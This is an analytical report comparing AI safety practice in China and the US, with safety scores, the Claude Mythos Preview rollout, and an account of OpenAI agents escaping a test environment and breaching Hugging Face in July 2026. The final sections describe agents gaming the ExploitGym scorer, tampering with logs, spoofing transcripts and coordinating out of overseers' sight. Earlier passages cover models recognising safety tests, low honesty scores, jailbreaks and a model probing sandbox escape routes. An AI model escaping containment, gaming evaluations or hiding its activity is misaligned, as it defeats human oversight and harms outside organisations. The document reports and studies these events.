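The state's priorities explain much of the laboratories' safety practice. People close to the regulators told Graylin that safety in practice means security and control of information. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and Triolo writes that in Chinese debate it has more often referred to public safety and social stability. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of advanced AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term. If companies mainly do what regulators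 check, they will put their effort into controlling content.

Those priorities may be changing. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for warning systems and emergency measures to keep AI "always under human control", as quoted in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. On 1 September, a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, called for vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* notes that China's 2025 national emergency plan put AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics, and infers that officials think AI could soon cause mass casualties, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a shared category. Speeches and plans show that officials know about these dangers, but companies have little reason to change their testing until regulators ask for the results.

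Being behind may also make Chinese laboratories less cautious. When an American company has already released a stronger model, a Chinese developer can reasonably expect its own model to add few new dangers. Chinese laboratories have often followed American ones in choosing what to build. According to China Media Project's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, DeepSeek's founder has said that he decided to hire language model researchers only after ChatGPT became popular.

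If this explanation is right, Chinese companies should become more careful as their models approach the frontier. Z.ai did so when it delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability. Concordia AI also reported in October 2026 that ByteDance had a new safety department. But Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which was also close to the frontier, soon after launching the model. Being a follower may be part of the explanation, but companies respond differently as they near the lead.

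Several people at the conference gave Graylin a different explanation: American chip controls leave Chinese laboratories with too little compute for proper testing. They argued that a company short of resources is more likely to cut corners, and that if Washington cared about safety it would let China have more chips. If they are right, export controls lengthen the American lead but make the follower less careful. That would matter because a follower can cause a disaster without catching up, as Stafford and colleagues' race model shows.

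Some safety work, such as OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss to test its worst-case risks, needs a lot of compute. Chinese developers also have engineers adapting models to domestic chips who could otherwise work on safety.

But basic tests take little money or time. UK AISI's simulated network attack cost less than $100 a run, and the China Media Project needed only a few minutes to get weapons instructions out of R1. Publishing the results of a test already run takes almost no compute. Graylin also reports that Chinese companies still train their frontier models largely on advanced Nvidia-class hardware, which they reach through partners abroad. A company that uses its best chips for training and leaves few for testing has chosen to do so, and it might do the same if it had more chips.

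The people making this argument also want the controls removed, and Graylin reports no figures from them on how much testing they have cut. The argument would be stronger if laboratories with better access to chips consistently did more safety testing than those with less. Without that comparison, scarce compute could plausibly explain fewer compute-heavy tests, but it is a poor explanation for weak safeguards against known jailbreaks.

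The companies may also do more than they disclose. SemiAnalysis stressed that a missing result doesn't prove that a company ran no test. According to Arab 48, DeepSeek says it evaluates its models for safety, attacks them to find weaknesses and manages risks internally. The results that companies submit to regulators may provide further evidence, but the public doesn't see them.

The state can discourage disclosure. Z.ai published a list of software vulnerabilities that its model GLM-5.3 had found, and said they were already public. It later removed the list and said that future findings would appear in state vulnerability databases. Colville sees the change as evidence that companies can disclose only what the government allows, though there may be good security reasons for controlling such information.

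Few independent organisations can fill the gap. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* argues that the main obstacle to safety work in China is money rather than ideology. The country has 539 billionaires, but charities must register, accept government supervision and work under the Communist Party's leadership. This makes it hard to fund an organisation that might criticise a leading AI company, and leaves the government with most of the responsibility.

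Tests by outsiders are therefore the best guide to how much safety work the companies do. They suggest that some of the companies that disclose little do real safety work and others do not. For example, GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking fairly well, while an old jailbreak worked on DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

### If Chinese laboratories took the lead

A Chinese laboratory at the frontier could no longer rely on American companies to encounter new dangers first. It would have to look for them itself, with little direction from the binding rules. Z.ai's two-week delay shows that a Chinese company can decide to wait, but it was short and is the only clear example so far.

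The Chinese state could probably make every company delay its model releases. In 2023, regulators held up chatbot releases for months while they worked out the rules. Sheehan thinks the system they have built since then could handle AI-enabled cyberattacks about as smoothly as any country's. He contrasts this with the Trump administration, which he says stumbled through its response to Mythos between April and July 2026. In *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China also describes Beijing as willing to slow model releases.

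Regulators have the power to stop a release but may not know when to use it. Their experience is mostly in testing political content, and judging whether a model can design a pathogen takes different skills. They may also hesitate for economic reasons. The CAC has not rushed to issue new binding laws since its generative AI rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Local leaders, who provide AI companies with offices and some compute, are accountable for jobs, growth and innovation as well as social stability.

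Officials might also want a powerful model for the state. ChinaTalk imagines three ways Beijing could respond to a Chinese model as capable as Mythos. It could let the company release the model with little interference, give access first to ministries and trusted companies, or keep the model inside laboratories and ministries. The last option would keep the weights away from criminals. It would also give the Chinese government sole use of the model, which is what supporters of an American lead fear, and would prevent outsiders from testing it.

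China's existing controls also come late in a model's development, mostly when a company offers a service to the public. But an agent can do damage while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Beijing's agent policy and the mandatory standard it is drafting may eventually cover incidents during testing. For now, a Chinese laboratory that had a serious incident of this kind would have to tell the authorities but not the public. American federal law doesn't guarantee public disclosure either, though OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several of their own incidents.

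## Company safety scores in the United States, China and Europe

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI developers from the United States, China and Europe on the same 37 safety indicators. American companies score higher than Chinese ones on average, but the gap between the best and worst American companies is much larger than the gap between the two national averages. The only European company has the lowest score. This is rough evidence that a country's politics or laws don't decide how carefully its companies build AI, because if they did, companies from the same country should have similar scores.

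### How the index works

The indicators fall into six domains:

- **Risk assessment:** tests of the current flagship model for dangerous capabilities, including tests by outsiders.
- **Current harms:** results on public safety benchmarks, plus privacy, watermarking, known incidents and military use.
- **Safety frameworks:** the developer's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model shows them.
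- **Existential safety:** plans and research for keeping control of far more capable systems.
- **Governance and accountability:** company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing:** openness about models and incidents, voluntary commitments, and the company's stance on AI laws.

The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China, then graded the companies. They graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

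| Company | Home | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | US (based in London) | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
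| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic comes first largely because it publishes more than the others. Its safety framework is the most detailed, and Anthropic is the only company that discloses both its models' standing instructions and a specification of how they should behave. It still earns a C+. None of the nine companies ran controlled trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and almost none got a truly independent review of its safety tests.

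### Country and company

The institute concludes that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one", because the three failing companies come from the United States, China and Europe. That is fair for the lowest scorers, but the top four companies are all American. When each American company is compared with each Chinese one, the American company scores higher in 13 of the 15 pairs. The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese companies 0.74, a gap of about one full grade.

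The American scores range from 0.65 to 2.66, a spread about twice that gap. Among the Chinese companies, xAI would rank third of four. Rankings also change quickly. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, xAI fell from fourth to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Safety practice under an American lead could therefore be very different depending on whether Anthropic or xAI was in front.

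### What a company gets credit for

The gap between the countries depends heavily on the domain. All three Chinese companies get an F for risk assessment, while the American companies average around 1.8. On current harms, the American companies average roughly 1.5 and the Chinese companies 1.4. These averages are approximate because they come from letter grades, but the difference between the two domains is large. Current harms is also the domain that depends least on a company's own documents, so much of the Chinese companies' deficit reflects what they haven't published. The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice.

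However, scores in the current harms domain may make Chinese companies look safer than they are. Reviewers marked down OpenAI and Google DeepMind over lawsuits about suicide and self-harm, Meta over children's safety, and xAI over sexualised images of real people, including minors. American courts and newspapers expose such cases more readily than Chinese ones do.

One of the ten information-sharing indicators is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Every American company except xAI answered it, but Z.ai was the only Chinese company that did.

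The index may also undercount safety work that companies describe only in Chinese or only to regulators. The institute tried to correct for this by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese laws, standards and drafts for each domain, but it still can't grade work disclosed only to the government. Ding reports that the state think tank CAICT tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai in July 2025, but the companies can't earn credit for the results because CAICT usually leaves out names. More openness wouldn't necessarily have raised the grades, since CAICT rated nine of the 15 models as medium risk and only four as lower than that.

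The reviewers faulted Z.ai for having no safety framework. In November 2026, three of its staff and five people from Concordia AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It argues that developers of open-weight models should respond to warning signs in tests earlier than developers of closed models, because open-weight developers can't step in after release. This is more specific than a general promise to follow the law. But the framework is guidance for all open-weight developers, and it should raise Z.ai's grade only if the company binds itself to it.

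The institute is an advocate as well as a grader. In a summary of the index, the Future of Life Institute (2026) says it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies. It gives credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. A company could reject that policy and still test its models thoroughly. But this is only one of 37 indicators, so it can't explain differences as large as those in the table. The institute also doesn't seem to favor its supporters. Elon Musk was an early supporter, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), and his company xAI received a failing grade.

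### Tests of the models themselves

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform avoids some of these problems by testing models instead of grading companies. It covers 15 developers and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. For each, it uses separate benchmarks to measure what a model can do and how safely it behaves. A model is most worrying when it combines high capability with low safety, and a risk index tracks this combination over time.

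In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, Concordia AI found that OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models were consistently low-risk in all four areas. DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models became riskier and then improved on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Biological risk rose sharply in Tencent's Hunyuan models, as did loss-of-control risk in xAI's Grok. On a benchmark of 31 jailbreak methods, only the GPT and Claude families always scored above 80 out of 100.

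Anthropic and OpenAI do well in these results and xAI does poorly, as in the index. This agreement is useful because Concordia works with Chinese developers such as Z.ai and has little reason to exaggerate American strengths.

On 29 May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* announced the platform's report for the first quarter of the year, which found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated. Safeguards against misuse make a model refuse dangerous requests. Loss-of-control safety concerns what the model does by itself, for example whether it misleads people about its abilities or actions. A company can therefore get much better at refusing bomb-making questions without making its agents easier to control. The platform's first report used honesty as an early warning sign of loss of control. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100 on honesty,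 and 30% scored below 50.

The index supports the same conclusion, since companies score lowest on existential safety, where even the best get only a D+. Concordia launched a second version of its platform in July 2026, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three American models and one Chinese model on text and tested two image generators. Most of the researchers work at Fudan University in Shanghai. The table shows the percentage of safe results in each text test.

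| Model | Developer | Standard benchmarks | Jailbreak attacks | 18 languages | Regulatory compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 91.59% | 54.26% | 77.50% | 90.22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 88.06% | 41.17% | 67.00% | 73.54% |
| Qwen3-VL | Alibaba | 80.19% | 33.42% | 64.00% | 77.11% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI | 66.60% | 46.39% | 45.97% | 45.97% |

Qwen beats Grok on three of the four tests and beats Gemini on compliance. It also beats both on tests that combine text with images, but it was the worst of the four models at resisting text jailbreaks. Ma and colleagues suggest that Qwen follows explicit rules well and fails when an attacker disguises the request. This would make sense if Alibaba had trained it mainly to satisfy regulators, although the compliance test drew on American and European rules, not Chinese ones.

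These scores may be somewhat unreliable. For three of the five benchmarks, the researchers used a Qwen model to remove easy questions, which probably left questions that Qwen models find hard. A different Qwen model then judged most of the benchmark answers, which could have helped Alibaba. Grok's identical scores on two unrelated tests look like a copying error.

High scores can also mislead when models recognise a test and behave better because of it. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, the Singapore laboratory Neo Research measured how often this happened in fictional scenarios that threatened a model's goals or continued operation. The rate was nearly 80% for Claude 4.5 Opus, 60% for Kimi K2.6, 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Test recognition may therefore have contributed more to Anthropic's good results on such scenarios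 than to DeepSeek's poor ones, and some of the measured American advantage in model safety could disappear in real use.

### Strict laws and safe companies

The Future of Life Institute calls the European Union a leader in AI safety regulation but ranks Europe's top AI company last on safety. Across the three jurisdictions, companies appear to score lower where rules on frontier AI are stricter.

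| Jurisdiction | Rules on frontier risks | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Safety obligations for developers of general-purpose models | 0.33 | One company |
| China | Binding rules on public services, guidance on frontier risks | 0.74 | 0.47–0.88 |
| United States | Some state laws, mostly voluntary practice | 1.78 | 0.65–2.66 |

Differences in capability and money could produce much of the pattern in the table, so it doesn't show that strict laws make companies careless. The three highest scorers build some of the world's strongest models. They meet new dangers first and can afford large safety teams. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the institute made its selection. However, xAI scored badly despite being a well-funded American company. The choice of companies also limits regional comparisons, because the institute chose them partly to have each region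 represented, and Mistral alone can't represent Europe.

A company's home country is also a poor guide to which laws bind it. The EU's obligations apply to American companies that offer their models in Europe. The institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. European law may therefore have improved American companies' scores more than Mistral's, though the American companies might have made these changes anyway.

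Chinese law seems to have raised scores a little. The institute says the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect the country's regulation, not their own leadership on safety. Those rules don't require tests for frontier risks, and the companies get an F for risk assessment. The leading American companies do more than any law requires, but they can stop doing so when they like. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement, as four American companies weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. A law that required the leaders' current practice would change Anthropic's score little, at least at first, but could change xAI's a lot.

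### Moving to escape safety rules

Moving to a country with laxer safety rules wouldn't free an AI developer from the rules that apply where its customers are. A developer offering a chatbot to the Chinese public must follow Chinese rules, and one serving European customers must follow European rules, wherever it is based, unless it gives up those markets. This limits the risk that a country would lose its lead because its safety rules drove developers away. Rules about how a company trains a model or tests it internally are easier to avoid by moving, because no customer is involved yet. Relocation could become a more serious problem if governments regulate those earlier stages.

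Companies can also lobby, which costs less than relocating. The index's reviewers noted that OpenAI opposed SB 53, a California AI safety law, and changed its position on legislation in Illinois within a month. A company may also have commercial reasons to stay. Mistral builds its defence business around European sovereignty, which would be hard to sell from the United States. Staying in France has not prevented it from scoring last on the index.

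Chinese companies that train models in Southeast Asia do so to use advanced American chips that export controls keep out of China. They are avoiding an American trade restriction, not a safety rule at home, and training abroad doesn't exempt them from China's rules on public AI services. This shows the effort companies will make to get computing power, but it reveals little about how they would respond to a requirement to test their models or publish the results. People who regard export controls as a safety measure may still reasonably call it evasion.

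None of the index's 37 indicators tracks whether a company has moved to avoid regulation. To test this properly, researchers would need to follow developers before and after a jurisdiction tightened its rules, and separate safety rules from other reasons to move, such as taxes, cheap electricity and access to investors. They would also need to count founders who chose another country from the start, because a list of companies that left would omit them. A threat to leave is much weaker evidence than a move, because a company that opposes a rule has reason to threaten to leave whether or not it would.

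## Claude Mythos Preview: what an American lead was used for

Supporters of an American lead say being first brings a security advantage and the leader will use it well. The clearest test of this is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to organisations that maintain widely used software. Some of them fixed security flaws remarkably quickly. The US government also seems to have had early access, reportedly for attack as well as defence.

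### What the model could do

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

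Anthropic picked those examples for a launch, but UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports independent results. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to finish the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the test that K3 and GLM-5.2 later took. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

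A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. With so few attempts, the difference could be luck. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done. Cooling Tower includes operational technology, the systems that run physical machinery, so it more closely resembles the infrastructure attacks that governments fear.

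Neither simulated network had anyone defending it, so these results, like K3's, don't show how the model would do against a well-defended one.

### What defenders gained

Anthropic called its restricted release Project Glasswing. It gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations, and promised up to $100 million in credits for their use of it. Anthropic had no plans for a general release of Mythos Preview and wanted better safeguards before it offered models this capable to everyone.

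The best-documented results come from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the company fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423, all fixed in a single release, and about 37 others, together nearly three-quarters of the total. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them.

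The model accounts for only part of the jump. Monthly fixes had already risen to between 60 and 70 in February and March. Mozilla had built a system around Claude Opus 4.6 that searched the browser's code file by file and ran tests to filter out false alarms. It then used Mythos Preview in the same system. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. An organisation with the same model but without the system or the staff would have gained much less.

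Not every bug represents an attack that Mozilla prevented, either, because Firefox has several layers of protection and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to take control of a computer. Mozilla's logs show the model repeatedly trying to escape by a route that an earlier redesign had closed.

By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries were joining, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic said the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching the flaws. Finding a flaw protects nobody until it is patched, and an unpatched flaw becomes more dangerous once other people's models can find it too. The head start therefore helped only to the extent that people fixed flaws during it, and Anthropic's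 total doesn't show how many they fixed.

Some of the benefit also reached other countries. People all over the world, including in China, use Linux and FFmpeg, and a fix to either protects everyone who installs it. If a Chinese lab had found and fixed the same flaws, it would have protected Americans too.

### If a Chinese laboratory had been first

Anthropic doubts that would have happened. Its *2028* paper argues that the Communist Party would have had first access to such a model and could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure.

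Ding, writing in ChinAI, concedes that Anthropic's claim has "some validity" because China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, which cover reporting software flaws to the state, might require a Chinese laboratory to share Mythos-like capabilities with the government first. But he quotes a study that found the rules unclear about which companies count as providers of network products, how closely an individual must be tied to such a company for the law to apply, and how serious a flaw must be before someone has to report it. The study also raised doubts about whether the responsible ministry could handle all the reports, and a model that finds thousands of flaws in a few weeks would greatly increase their number.

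A duty to report flaws also differs from a duty to hand over the model. The state could use reported flaws to attack systems only until their owners patched them, but with the model it could keep finding new ones.

Still, Beijing may not need a clear legal rule to get either. Z.ai withdrew its list of flaws found by GLM-5.3, which suggests that a Chinese laboratory's discoveries already pass through official channels. Anthropic is probably right that the Chinese state would have had early access, though more because of the government's general power over companies than because of this regulation's wording.

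It is much less certain that this access would have led to successful attacks on American infrastructure. UK AISI's tests can't settle this because they left out defenders. Ding isn't convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders, and he notes that many of Mozilla's systems were relatively hardened. But Firefox is a favourable example, because Mozilla has spent years attacking its own browser to find weaknesses, and a small water company may never have tested its systems that way.

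### Washington's own early access

The American state also appears to have got the model early. In April, two unnamed sources told Axios that the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying, was using Mythos Preview (*Scoop*, 2026). One of them said the agency was among the organisations with access that Anthropic had not named. The NSA's British counterparts have said they can use the model through UK AISI. Reuters could not immediately verify the report about the NSA (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026).

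Most organisations with access to Mythos were using it to scan their own systems for flaws. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* summarises a Financial Times report that the NSA was using it for offensive work, and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were at the agency to adapt the model and support its use. Mythos could help the NSA break into networks in China or Iran. It is unclear whether it has done so, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*.

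If these reports are right, the American government got much the same thing Anthropic feared the Chinese government would get. An American may reasonably prefer this outcome, but it is a gain in American power, and people in other countries have less reason to call it a gain in safety. It could also conflict with Glasswing's purpose, because an agency that breaks into foreign networks has a reason to leave some flaws unfixed.

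An American AI company has far more room to resist its government than a Chinese one would. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or the development of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and tried to cut it off. Anthropic challenged this in court and stayed in business, while the NSA, which is part of the same department, reportedly kept using its model.

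The US government also restricts American companies. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was the successor to Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 was a widely released model with stronger safeguards. To comply, Anthropic had to switch off both models for all customers. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said it had seen the method used to find only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

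That is one party's account of a dispute. But the order treated British and Chinese engineers alike, so an American lead does not guarantee access for America's allies. By October, Anthropic was offering a newer version, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualified for one of three levels of access.

### How long the advantage lasted

Anthropic was barely ahead of its nearest American rival. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as the first version of Mythos Preview, and UK AISI dates both models' leaps in ability to April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that sceptics point to GPT-5.5 matching Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and to the lack of any catastrophe after its launch. This counts against the most alarming descriptions of Mythos, but a few months without a catastrophe are weak evidence about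 the danger, especially since attackers also need time to adopt new tools.

Chinese laboratories took longer. UK AISI and CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched 100 days after Anthropic's announcement, finished the same attack in only one of ten attempts. If open-weight models stayed the usual four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, one would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. UK AISI warns against using its estimate of this lag that way, because nobody knows whether open models will repeat such a large jump on the same schedule. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

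The American lead on this capability lasted at least three months and may have lasted about a year. That was long enough for Mozilla to fix hundreds of bugs, but not long for a hospital that depends on old software and has to wait for someone else to write the patch.

A month of lead also matters more when AI improves faster. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a leader seven months ahead can complete tasks almost three times as long as the follower can. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than the trend predicted, though UK AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun.

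### Rivals using American models

A lead gives much less protection if the leader's companies sell their models to almost anyone, because rivals can use those models without waiting for their own laboratories to catch up. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic disclosed that a group it called GTG-1002, and linked to the Chinese state, had used Claude in a hacking campaign.

According to The Conversation, Anthropic reported on 10 September 2026 that foreign users, including some in China, Russia and Iran, had used Claude for cyber operations, surveillance, fraud and influence campaigns, and to support weapons development. The report includes five case studies of work that could have helped someone develop biological weapons. Google also found people linked to those three countries and North Korea trying to use its Gemini model for hacking, espionage and disinformation.

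Because these models are closed, the companies could at least see the misuse and act on it. But a company can report only what it notices, so the true number of cases is probably higher.

Anthropic avoided much of this risk with Mythos Preview by restricting who could use it, though the restriction may not have worked perfectly. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that unauthorised users reached the model through a contractor. An AI system wrote that summary, so it needs confirmation. American models have also broken into real organisations' systems while their own developers were testing them, so misuse by outsiders isn't the only danger.

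### How quickly armed forces can use a new model

Anthropic argues for an American lead partly on the grounds that when a model gains a new ability to select targets autonomously, find software flaws or coordinate drone swarms, the government that controls the model can deploy that ability "in weeks, not years". If so, even a short Chinese lead could be a serious military threat.

Ding thinks this misreads history. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, those used throughout an economy, like electricity, and found that all of them spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and its main effects were on communication, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. He also says in ChinAI that Anthropic's source for "weeks" is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing equipment has become very short, and that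 people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Putting a better model into an existing system can be quick. Mozilla found the change to Mythos Preview trivial once its bug-hunting system was running, and the first report of the NSA using the model came 12 days after Anthropic announced it. Building the system takes much longer. US Cyber Command, which runs the American military's cyber operations, got its first dedicated funding for AI in 2026 after years of preparation in the Pentagon and Congress, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). It is spending some of the money on a way to switch between models as they improve, so its next switch should be faster.

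"Weeks" is therefore believable for finding software flaws, at least in an agency that is ready for it, but much less believable for drone swarms, which need factories, trained crews and commanders who trust them.

If AI takes ten years or more to change the military balance, a seven-month lead matters little outside cyber operations, and the long-term drawbacks of export controls matter more. Ding's main worry is that the controls push China to build its own advanced chips. He also disputes Anthropic's fear that China would make better use of equally good models. Chinese businesses, for example, have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate.

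Recursive improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, is the strongest reason to think that AI could spread faster than electricity did. Ding accepts the possibility but expects organisations to slow the spread. His example is an OpenAI project in which three engineers set out to build a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time, they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and they had to switch to designing instructions and checks for it. An army would find such a change far harder. But the three engineers did reorganise their work around AI, and better models should leave less to clean up.

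Suppose that an army needs ten years to adopt a new technology, four for design, programming and testing and six for buying equipment, training people and changing how units work. If recursively improving AI made the technical work ten times faster, the total would fall to 6.4 years. Even if the technical work took no time, the other six years would remain. AI would also have to speed up the purchasing, training and reorganisation before the army could adopt the technology in weeks. Cyber operations already come closest to that speed, because the weapon is software and the computers to run it are in place.

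## Incidents, pauses and changed pledges at the leading American laboratories in 2026

In 2026 American laboratories were about half a year ahead of their Chinese rivals, which should have made them careful if a comfortable national lead has that effect. That year OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models. Both companies then held back training or releases, at some disadvantage to themselves. But they mostly did so after something had gone wrong, and the rivals closest behind them were American.

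### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, the testers had switched off the safeguards that customers get so that they could see the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The models reached the public internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that the company might host material relevant to the test.

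METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they had set up themselves, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. They then worked together for days to get the test's scorer to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

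Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and they don't seem to have intended any damage. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers to the test, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. In both accounts the agents were after a better score, which means that an ordinary test was enough to set off a real attack.

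METR's account is limited because three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week of activity. They also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so the agents' own records are not fully reliable. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces their statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

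The agents ran their own code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service, and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained passwords and keys, a limited amount of internal data, and four private code repositories. They also copied some private data into public repositories and tried to change Hugging Face's source code, though the change never reached the live service. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected, but agents also gained administrator-level control over parts of its research systems.

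### How it came to light

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and contained it without knowing who was responsible. It reported the attack to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in its research systems, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI publicly named its models as responsible on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

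There had been earlier signs. In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another and gained internet access they should not have had, and an internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using shared software as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the shared software had crashed, responders found that someone had taken over its administrator controls. OpenAI spent two days fixing the weaknesses it knew about and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, but the agents were on the internet again a day later.

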